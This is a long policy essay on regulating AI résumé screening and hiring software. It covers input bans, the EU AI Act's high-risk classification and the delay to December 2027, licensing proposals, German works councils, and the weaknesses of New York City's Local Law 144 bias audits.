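Vendors would still need a way to collect evidence during the moratorium. An employer could have the software score applicants, hide the scores from everyone involved in hiring, and later compare them with the performance of the people it hired. The employer would need about 200 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 at the usual 5% significance level. Few employers hire that many people for one type of job, so vendors would have to combine results from several customers. The study also wouldn't directly measure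 how rejected applicants would have performed, and biased performance reviews could distort its results.

The test for ending a moratorium would need to cover reliability as well as prediction. Regulators could require a correlation of at least 0.90 between candidates' scores before and after an irrelevant change, such as a different file format. Crystal would have failed this test for two of its four traits. Humantic would have passed on file format but failed badly when a résumé included a LinkedIn link, so regulators could not let vendors choose which changes to test.

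A ban on inputs would prevent employers from giving hiring software material such as social media posts or recordings of applicants' voices. Its main advantage is that a language model cannot draw conclusions from information it never receives, whatever the recruiter asks. Regulators could check which files entered the system without working out what the model inferred from them. Social media posts are good candidates for a ban because they often reveal religion, politics or dialect and usually have little to do with the job. Matching accounts to people is also error-prone. Rhea and colleagues found that Humantic connected a pop star's Twitter account to a software engineer with the same name.

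The ban would have to cover material that the vendor finds on its own. When Rhea and colleagues submitted documents containing only an email address, Humantic returned names, photographs and work histories from LinkedIn. Legislators would also need to decide whether LinkedIn counts as social media, since recruiters often use it in place of a résumé. An input ban would not remove clues in the résumé itself. In spoken interviews, keeping the audio from the scoring model would prevent inferences from tone, but the transcript could still reveal the applicant's dialect.

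An input ban seems better than a moratorium for social media posts, because the posts reveal so much private information that even a valid score might not justify using them. A moratorium makes more sense for personality scores based on résumés, because résumés are relevant to the job and evidence could settle whether the inference works. But somebody would have to decide when the evidence was good enough, and a moratorium lifted one product at a time is in effect a requirement for approval before use.

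## Requiring approval before a system is sold or used

Under the EU's AI Act, the vendor that sells hiring software will usually decide whether it meets the legal standards. The Act classes most screening software as "high-risk", which means it is legal but must first meet a list of requirements. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. Some academics want a public authority to give or refuse permission instead. German law already gives employees' representatives something close to a veto over parts of the hiring process.

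### Which hiring systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 4 covers AI systems meant for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job adverts, filter applications or evaluate candidates. It also covers systems for decisions about promotion and dismissal. The reason, given in Recital 57 of the Act's preamble, is that such systems may perpetuate discrimination against women, certain age groups, disabled people and ethnic minorities. A product counts as high-risk because of its purpose, whether or not anyone has shown that it discriminates.

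A vendor can claim an exemption if its system poses no significant risk and does not materially influence the decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists the four kinds of system that may qualify: those that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

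A system that profiles people cannot be exempt from the rules. In EU data protection law, profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, such as by predicting their performance at work. Software that scores an applicant's suitability does this almost by definition, so the vendor of a résumé ranker cannot avoid the rules by saying that the score only helps the recruiter prepare to decide.

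The examples below come from the European Commission's *Employment* page.

| What the software does | Commission's view |
|---|---|
| Ranks or filters résumés against a job description | High-risk |
| Scores applicants' written or spoken answers | High-risk |
| Searches websites and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Turns background checks into a risk score | High-risk |
| Chooses which social media users see a job advert | High-risk |
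| Extracts information from résumés into a searchable database | Exempt |
| Checks a licence against an official register | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Helps applicants tailor their own résumés | Not covered |

The ranking tool the European Commission describes is high-risk even though recruiters can override its scores, because the scores are a main input to their decision. In its *Employment Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald draws the same lesson from the Commission's draft guidelines and warns employers that adding a human reviewer will not by itself change the classification. The Commission published the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* for consultation in May 2026. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

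The exemption for résumé parsers is the most doubtful. The Commission reasons that organising information has no material effect on who gets the job. But a parser's mistakes, such as a false gap in employment, can lower the score a ranker later gives the applicant. The Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and access the vendor will receive. This requirement does not help if the employer bought the parser separately.

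A vendor that claims an exemption must still record its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in a public EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules, also removed the requirement that these entries summarize why the vendor considers the system exempt. Rejected job applicants cannot ask for the full reasoning, though national authorities can.

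### What the vendor has to do

The vendor starts with risk management, which requires it to identify the foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and rights, reduce them, test the result, and repeat the process for as long as the product is in use. For a résumé ranker, those risks should include marking people down for an employment gap caused by illness or for writing in a stigmatised dialect.

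The data governance rules require vendors to train and test their systems on relevant and sufficiently representative data, and to look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination. Testing for some kinds of bias can be difficult in Europe, because the vendor needs to know applicants' ethnicity or health, and data protection law restricts the use of both. The amended Act lets vendors use such data when synthetic or anonymised data would not work, provided they secure it and delete it afterwards. It also forbids them to pass the data to anyone else, which could make it hard for an outside tester to check the results.

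The vendor then writes technical documentation that explains how the system works, how the vendor tested it and where it performs badly. The system must keep logs, allow a person to oversee it and come with instructions for the employer. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified documentation form and a simpler quality management system.

The last step before sale is the conformity assessment, in which the vendor of a hiring system checks its own documentation and quality management against the Act. If the system passes, the vendor signs a declaration that it complies, adds the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and registers the product in the EU database. The vendor must keep monitoring the product after sale and repeat the assessment if it changes the product substantially.

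Under the EU AI Act, software that screens job applicants does not need approval from outside the company before it is used. Among the uses in Annex III, the Act currently provides for outside assessors only for biometric systems. *Article 43*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, shows that the Commission can extend this to hiring without a new law. The Commission would first have to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough qualified assessors.

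Critics would worry less about self-assessment if the Act set clear thresholds, but it sets no minimum accuracy for a hiring score and no maximum gap between groups. A vendor that finds an impact ratio of 0.75 has to decide for itself whether this is acceptable, subject to ordinary discrimination law. Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail, and a company that follows the official ones can presume that it complies. Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, cite a complaint by Veale and Borgesius that the bodies writing these standards are poorly equipped to judge questions of civil rights.

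Still, the paperwork should be useful. Vendors often publish almost nothing about how they validate their products, and the Act will require them to document this for regulators to inspect on demand. Authorities that enforce discrimination law can also obtain the documents through the regulator. Signing a false declaration leaves a vendor in a worse position than if no declaration had been required.

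### The employer's duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, an employer using a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor how the system performs and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system, and report serious problems to the vendor and the authorities.

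An employer that uses a high-risk system on its existing staff must inform them and their representatives beforehand. Public bodies must register their use of the system, but according to Steptoe's *Obligations for deployers of high risk AI*, private employers may do so voluntarily. The Act also requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, but an ordinary private company does not have to do this for a hiring tool.

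These duties are much lighter than the vendor's. That division makes sense when the employer buys a finished product, but less so for faults that depend on how the employer uses it. A vendor cannot fully assess a cut-off that each customer chooses, or the effect of a job advert it has never seen.

### When an employer becomes the vendor

An employer takes on the vendor's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The third case matters most for language models. Suppose a company subscribes to a general chatbot for drafting emails, and its HR department then connects it to the applicant database and writes a standard prompt telling it to score every résumé out of 100. The company has built a recruitment system, so it must carry out the risk management, testing, documentation and conformity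 assessment itself.

How the Act applies is less clear when one recruiter pastes two résumés into a chatbot and asks which is better. The Act has no minimum scale, but requiring a full conformity assessment for a single question would be odd. So would letting a company avoid the rules by having 50 recruiters paste in résumés by hand.

The maker of the original system normally has to help the employer comply. According to the European Union, this includes providing technical documentation, describing known failures and giving access for testing. But the maker has no such duty if it clearly prohibited customers from turning its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the employer responsible for all the duties without much of the information it needs to fulfil them. The separate rule about written agreements with suppliers also covers general-purpose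 models, and it is unclear how the two rules interact.

This may be a reasonable result, because it pushes employers towards products that a vendor designed and tested for hiring. Companies with lawyers will probably choose such products. But a small firm whose manager uses a chatbot to sort 80 applications may never learn that it legally counts as a provider of high-risk AI, and a regulator would have few ways to detect the chatbot's use.

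### The postponement to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them for hiring systems until December 2027. Systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, have until August 2028.

Legislators gave two main reasons. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act relies on. Without them, companies faced higher costs than expected and would have had to interpret vague requirements on their own. A small vendor could have spent a lot of money on tests that did not meet the eventual standards.

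The reasons for the delay are weaker for hiring than for most other uses. Vendors of hiring software assess themselves, so they did not need to wait for outside assessors. Employers do not need a technical standard to put a trained person in charge of a system or to tell applicants about it. Legislators could have kept the original date for those duties and delayed only the testing requirements for vendors. Instead, applicants will be screened for another 16 months without these protections, and vendors that prepared on time have lost their advantage.

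The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a vendor has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers employers that use the system. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030. A vendor could therefore release a system that ranks applicants in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the requirements.

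Software changes often, and a vendor that replaces its language model may well lose the exemption. But the amendment does not specify how large a change has to be to end the exemption. It also gives vendors a reason to avoid redesigning a product, even when a new design would discriminate less.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect earlier, in January 2026. Its "high-impact" category includes AI for judgements that greatly affect people's rights, such as hiring and loan decisions. Companies that develop or offer such systems must manage risks, provide human oversight, keep records and explain results as far as is technically possible. They can ask the science ministry whether their system is high-impact, but do not need the ministry's permission to sell it. An employer that simply uses a purchased tool may fall outside these duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000,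 and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### Licensing and the drug-approval model

Malgieri and Pasquale call the AI Act's approach "timid" and want high-risk AI to be unlawful until its developer shows a public authority that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. The developer would submit a written justification, the authority would publish it or a summary, and regulators would review the decision periodically. Licence fees would help pay for the work.

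Supporters of prior approval argue that acting after a system is in use is too weak. Lawsuits take years, regulators have less money than the companies they supervise, and a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business. People may also depend on a product by the time a regulator bans it. For example, an employer that has dismissed half its recruiters cannot easily switch off its screening software.

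"Appropriate" is the most important of the five criteria for hiring, because it lets an authority refuse a system that is accurate and treats groups equally. Malgieri and Pasquale point to credit scores, which many American states restrict employers from using. Legislators decided that employers should not judge applicants by these scores, even if the scores predict something about them. A licensing authority could make similar decisions about personality scores or social media posts, though it is debatable whether officials should make them instead of elected legislators.

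*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a United States agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The agency would sort algorithms by complexity and potential for harm. It could keep the most dangerous ones off the market until trials showed they were safe and effective, and could limit how people used them afterwards. Many simple programs would need no approval. Tutt expected courts to struggle with complex software and wanted national rules and expert staff.

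A clear advantage of approving hiring systems the way medicines are approved is that vendors, like drug companies, would have to show that their products work. The AI Act concentrates on risk, so a vendor can meet many of its requirements without showing that a score helps anyone choose better staff. Jabarian and Henkel's experiment with AI interviews showed that trials are possible in hiring. A vendor could randomly assign some vacancies to its ranker and others to the employer's usual process, then compare who got the jobs and how well they did.

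But a drug stays the same after approval, whereas a language model may change every few months. A ranker's results also depend on the job advert, the cut-off and the people who apply. Approval would have to cover a particular version and a defined range of uses, such as ranking applicants for call-centre jobs in English with a cut-off that passes at least 20% of them. Employers would learn little about their own case from a much broader approval. Narrower approvals could soon leave the authority with thousands of requests to process.

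Licensing has critics on both sides of the debate about regulation. The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* opposes it on free-market grounds. The AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* takes the idea more seriously but warns of "check-box certification", in which companies comply only formally and regulators neglect the enforcement powers they already have. Companies could also gain influence over the agency that licenses them. An employer accused of discrimination might cite the licence as proof that its software was fair, even if the approval had covered a different cut-off score.

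Malgieri and Pasquale also expect free speech objections, mainly in the United States, where companies may argue that producing a score is a form of expression. They reply that a licence resembles a parade permit, and cite an Illinois court that applied a moderately strict test when the facial recognition company Clearview AI challenged a biometric privacy law. American courts might still treat a licence differently when the software produces text.

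### What a résumé ranker would have to prove

An approval body would first need to know what a system's score means. A vendor might claim that the score estimates whether someone meets the stated requirements, or that it predicts performance in the job. Testing the first claim requires comparing the scores with careful human assessments of the same résumés. Testing the second requires data on how people performed once hired, and it takes about 200 hires to detect a modest correlation. A vendor seeking approval for ten kinds of job might need data on 2,000 hires.

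The authority would then test reliability by changing the file format, layout or order of the applications. It would also submit pairs of résumés that differed only in a name, a dialect feature or an employment gap. These tests are cheap, and the authority could run them itself with material the vendor had never seen. Vendors would then have little reason to build a model that does well only on a published test.

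Comparing selection rates for real applicants takes far more data. For two groups of equal size with selection rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The figure 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the ranker passes 50% of one group and 40% of the other, the vendor needs about 385 applicants from each. If it passes 20% and 16%, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the vendor needs about 1,445 from each. If the disadvantaged group makes up only 5% of applicants at these lower pass rates, the vendor needs around 700 of its members and 14,000 applications in total. For small groups, such as deaf people, even a large vendor may never have enough applicants.

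The approval body should also ask what alternatives the vendor tried, since an equally accurate model may produce smaller disparities. It would need a plan for updates that specifies which changes require new tests.

Most of the costs of approval are the same whether a vendor has ten customers or a thousand. Suppose the required evidence costs €200,000. A vendor with 1,000 customers can recover this by charging each of them €200, but one with ten customers would have to charge €20,000. The small vendor also has less data and may have to pay for access to someone else's. A strict system could therefore leave a few large companies controlling the market, so that more employers used the same model and more applicants faced the same errors wherever they applied.

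Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with the largest companies, such as those whose systems affect more than a million people. A start-up with 20 customers that each receive 10,000 applications would reach at most 200,000 people and fall below that threshold. They prefer lighter requirements for small vendors over a full exemption, because a small company can also build a harmful product.

A provisional licence might work better than a size threshold. The authority could run the cheap reliability and paired tests on every ranker, then allow a new product at a few employers, with people making the decisions, while the vendor collected evidence of validity. Regulators could also maintain shared test data so that start-ups would not each have to buy their own. Full approval seems worthwhile for software that claims to predict performance or personality, but for a keyword search that recruiters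 can inspect, the cost would probably outweigh the benefit.

### Consent from workers' representatives

An employer may also need permission from inside the company. The AI Act only requires the employer to inform workers and their representatives, but Article 2(11) (in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) lets member states keep or pass laws that protect workers better. The European Commission's *Recital 92* confirms that existing duties to inform and consult workers still apply.

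Germany has some of the strongest such rights. In many German workplaces, employees elect a works council, and the Works Constitution Act requires the employer to get the council's agreement on guidelines for selecting people to hire, transfer or dismiss. Since 2021, the Act has explicitly covered guidelines that the employer uses AI to draw up. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. A works council can therefore insist on conditions, such as a rule against counting employment gaps, but it does not have an unlimited veto.

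It is less certain whether a ranker that learned its own criteria counts as a selection guideline. The council may still be able to intervene, because it must also approve technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Hiring software usually records which files recruiters open and how quickly they work, and recruiters are employees even though applicants are not. The council can use its rights over that monitoring to negotiate about the software as a whole.

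This right also has limits. In 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts in a web browser, partly because the employer could not see what they did there. A recruiter who screens résumés through a personal ChatGPT account might therefore avoid the council's control over monitoring technology. When the council has to assess AI, it can bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense, which helps when neither side fully understands the product.

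In Britain, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), a federation of trade unions, published a draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill in April 2024. It would require an employer to assess the risks of a system before using it for important decisions, and to consult workers about it. The duty to consult is weaker than the German right, because an employer that has consulted properly can go ahead even if the workers object. The bill is a campaign proposal and has no legal force.

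Applicants have no representatives of their own under either arrangement. The TUC's bill would give jobseekers some individual rights, but employers would consult only the people who already work for them. In German companies with more than 20 eligible employees, the works council must approve each hire and can ask to see rejected applicants' documents, so it could notice that the software was rejecting good candidates. But its members answer to current employees, who may prefer that vacancies go to colleagues. Council members have much more reason to resist software that helps decide dismissals, because the people at risk can vote for them. Equality bodies or disability organisations could speak for applicants before an employer introduced a system, but neither the German law nor the British bill gives them that role.

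## Requiring bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, can require employers that use hiring software to pay for a bias audit every year and publish a summary, though they don't need a regulator's approval to use the software. The city was the first jurisdiction to require such audits of commercial hiring tools. It held two public hearings and revised its detailed rules before enforcement began on 5 July 2023, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported. The law has produced some useful data, but few employers have published audits and the required calculations are crude, so nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination.

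### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) gives the definition, which covers any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" its own judgement in hiring or promotion. The tool's output must be something simple, such as a score, a category or a ranking. The city's rules count a tool as substantially assisting or replacing judgement if the employer does one of three things:

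- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's opinion.

Suppose two companies buy the same résumé ranker and also assess candidates with an interview and a work sample. The company that gives the ranker's score 40% of the weight and the other two 30% each needs an audit, but the company that weights all three equally does not, although the score still determines a third of the result.

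The law firm Fisher Phillips calls this a loophole, because employers can avoid the law by having human managers play the main part in decisions. The firm describes proposed state bills that would close the loophole and let applicants sue both employers and vendors. An employer whose software automatically rejects everyone below a cut-off seems to be covered, since it relies on the score alone at that stage. But employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, found no formal way to challenge their decision.

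### What the auditor does and what the employer publishes

The employer must hire an independent auditor with no financial stake in the company or the result, but it still chooses and pays that auditor. The law places no duties on vendors, even though most employers lease their tools from them. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that a vendor can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

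For a tool that passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. The summary must also state how many applicants the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown. The auditor can omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading results from small samples, but it removed 20% of the impact ratios in the audits that *Null Compliance* examined, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

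The employer then posts the summary on the jobs section of its website and tells applicants that it uses the tool. Local Law 144 does not require any particular impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and legally keep using the tool under that law, although it might be breaking discrimination law.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. The real maximum could be higher, because the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant. Applicants cannot sue under the law.

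### How the median can hide a gap

The calculation is different for tools that give scores. The auditor finds the median score of all the applicants in the sample. Each group's "scoring rate" is the share of its members who score above that median, and the impact ratio compares these rates.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply, and the software scores them as follows.

| Position in the ranking | Group A | Group B |
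|---|---|---|
| Top 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Next 80, still above the median | 37 | 43 |
| Below the median | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

In group A, 52 of 100 people score above the median, compared with 48 of 100 in group B. The audit's impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.52, or 0.92, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, it selects 15% of group A and 5% of group B, a ratio of 0.33. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time.

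Conversely, one group can score lower overall but do equally well among the strongest applicants. With two groups of 100 people each, the published ratio drops below 0.8 only if 44 or fewer people in one group score above the median. The ratio is therefore of little use in assessing an employer that shortlists one applicant in ten.

The median is convenient because an auditor can calculate it without knowing any employer's cut-off. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic because it ignores the cut-offs that employers choose and that applicants' results depend on.

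### How many employers published audits

A few months after enforcement began, Cornell University researchers looked for the audits as a job seeker would. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes searching each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The study found 18 audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

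These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. If the students found no audit for an employer, it might not use a covered tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have posted the audit somewhere the students did not look, or commissioned one and illegally kept it private. The researchers use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart, and so cannot count the employers that fail to comply.

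The sample also consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, and the researchers drew it from a list that included companies they already knew had published audits. The share among all New York employers may therefore be below 5%, though smaller employers are also less likely to use these tools.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers that avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. These cases are some of the best evidence that the law changed what employers do. The effect on applicants depends on how those employers screened people instead.

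In the audits that employers published, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. Most of the tools may have treated groups fairly equally, or employers may have withheld unfavorable audits. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The Cornell researchers also knew of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8, though they could not find out why.

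Employers have a clear reason to hide a bad result. A published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants or federal officials bring a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines. Hiding one carried little risk as long as the city was not checking.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including reports from about 2% of the Fortune 500. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on this issue, but the team published its data and code so others can check the analysis.

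In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The Cornell figure of nine out of 386 counts individual ratios rather than audits, so the two can't be compared directly. A full audit can contain 23 ratios, for two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and the 14 combinations, and one low ratio is enough to put the audit in the 53%. Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially when an auditor compares a small group with whichever group did best. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The remaining sets showed no clear pattern.

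Missing data make the ratios much less informative. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits were missing this information for far more people than they included. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *n* people are known to belong to a group, *s* of them passed, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate is somewhere between

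*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women pass, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The published ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's excludes those 50 and is 0.90. If all 50 were women and none passed, the women's rate would be 45/150, or 0.30, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If all 50 were women and all passed, the ratio would be 1.27.

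Under the worst assumption about the missing applicants, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might actually be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. If the missing applicants belonged to the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure would fall to 28%, which is still pessimistic because it assumes that none of a group's missing applicants passed. A published ratio of 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a tool is unbiased, though the calculation does not show that the tools were biased.

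An employer's audit may also contain little information about that employer, because the rules let auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool. Suppose one company passes 50 of its 100 male applicants and 25 of its 100 female applicants, so the ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.5. The vendor's other customers pass 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women. In the pooled audit, 50% of men and 47.5% of women pass, so the company can publish a ratio of 0.95. Gerchick and colleagues found that reports on Hirevue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to include results from the same analyses. Pooling could explain this, but readers could not confirm it.

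Auditors can use test data when there is too little real data, and about 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the scores showed nothing about how the tool treats applicants. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer had started using the tool, which the law requires. In 62%, they could not identify the job. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers or auditors had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

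Companies still used audits as advertising. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although its public summary did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor marked tools as "passed" even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool.

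### Enforcement by the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective". The department had found one problem in the audits of 32 companies, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

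All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so neither count includes employers that published none. Those employers are the hardest to catch through complaints, because applicants rarely know what software rejected them.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more help from the city's technology office. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, to study why it received so few complaints, or to investigate all the possible violations that the Comptroller had found. Without those steps, the changes it accepted are unlikely to catch employers that quietly ignore the law.

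It is unclear how much more the department could do under the law. *Null Compliance* describes it as unable to start investigations on its own, but Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller considered the department legally able to enforce the law proactively, though it rarely did. Timko and Schmidt's company, DCI Consulting Group, conducts bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. Still, the Comptroller's staff interviewed the department and reviewed its procedures, so their reading deserves more weight than an outsider's.

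The city took a tougher approach in 2026. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani gave it more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new division for research and data analysis, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. That should make it riskier to ignore Local Law 144, but Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, and the law's definition would still exempt many employers, even with extra investigators.

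### What the audits leave out

An employer can comply with Local Law 144 without any evidence that its tool identifies good workers. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central question under American civil rights law is whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. The city's audits do not test this. They also depend on someone else to act on a bad result, and federal action has become less likely because, as Burrows describes, the Trump administration is attacking the disparate impact rule.

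The audits cover race, ethnicity and sex, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Groves and colleagues, as summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, found that industry lobbying helped keep the law this narrow. Leaving out age is hard to defend. *Null Compliance* notes that the first federal settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a system that automatically rejected older applicants. Employers could usually estimate age from graduation dates.

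Disability is harder to audit in this way. Many disabled applicants do not tell employers about their disability, and those who do may have very different needs. A single selection rate for all of them could hide that a voice interview works well for wheelchair users but badly for deaf applicants. Testing the speech recogniser on deaf speakers would reveal more.

Comparing racial groups can also miss bias against a dialect. Suppose 100 Black applicants answer interview questions, 80 in Standardized American English and 20 in African American English. The software passes 44 of the 80 (55%) but only 4 of the 20 (20%), so 48% of Black applicants pass overall. If 50% of White applicants pass, the impact ratio is 0.96 despite the gap between dialects. The numbers are invented, but Törnberg found that current models can favour Black names while marking down the dialect, so the two effects could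 cancel out in an average. An auditor could detect the problem by submitting the same answers in both dialects, but the law doesn't require this.

### The argument that these laws miss their aim

Some lawyers on the employers' side consider laws like New York's mostly for show. Kelley and Rogers argue in *The Sound and Fury of Regulating AI in the Workplace* (Harvard Journal on Legislation, 2025) that politicians have loudly supported regulating AI at work while avoiding rules strong enough to anger businesses. Kelley has also written for Littler Mendelson, a law firm that represents employers.

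They are largely right that legislators pass these laws in a hurry and leave important terms vague, a complaint civil rights groups also made about New York's law in 2021. They also object that employers who recruit nationally face different rules in different places. An employer that publishes its audit pays for the work and risks a lawsuit, while a competitor that decides the law does not apply avoids both.

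Some of Kelley and Rogers's evidence is weaker. They say it was predictable that the city had received no complaints by 2024, because there was little evidence that employers were using AI to hire. The Comptroller's test calls suggest another reason, which is that complaints often failed to reach the department. They also write that the Cornell study found most employers had opted out of complying, but the study explains at length why it could not establish this.

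They also point out that discrimination law already applies to decisions made with software, so new laws may be unnecessary. But a rejected applicant who suspects disparate impact needs to know how many people from each group the tool passed, and the employer or vendor has those numbers. A good audit would publish them, so the existing law is a reason to improve audits. Kelley and Rogers are more hopeful about companies regulating themselves, which is hard to reconcile with auditors' reports of clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it.

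### Proposals for better audits

Ajunwa argued for a legal duty to audit hiring software in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2020), before Local Law 144 was passed. If such a duty covered every tool that scores or rejects applicants, employers could no longer avoid an audit by giving the score slightly less weight. The table lists other reforms, mostly from Gerchick and colleagues, and how much each would help.

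| Problem | Proposed reform | Would it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Audits are hard to find and old ones disappear | A public register that keeps every audit | Yes |
| Employers withhold bad results | Register the audit before using the tool | Yes, if the regulator checks which employers use tools |
| The median ignores the employer's cut-off | Report results across the whole range of scores | Yes |
| Pooled data hide one employer's results | Explain whose data the audit uses, and publish the employer's cut-offs | Partly, since small employers have too few applicants for separate results |
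| Applicants' race or sex is unknown | Publish the range of possible ratios | It shows the uncertainty but doesn't remove it |
| Audits leave out age and disability | Add more protected groups | Yes for age, only partly for disability |

Auditors also need better access to the software. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting them run any test through a secure connection, without seeing the vendor's code or the model's internal numbers. An auditor could then run paired tests, in which two applications differ only in a detail such as dialect. Vendors would have to cooperate, but New York City can regulate employers within its borders and has little power over vendors based elsewhere, so a state or national law would be more effective. Until one exists, a large employer could make access a condition of its contract with the vendor.

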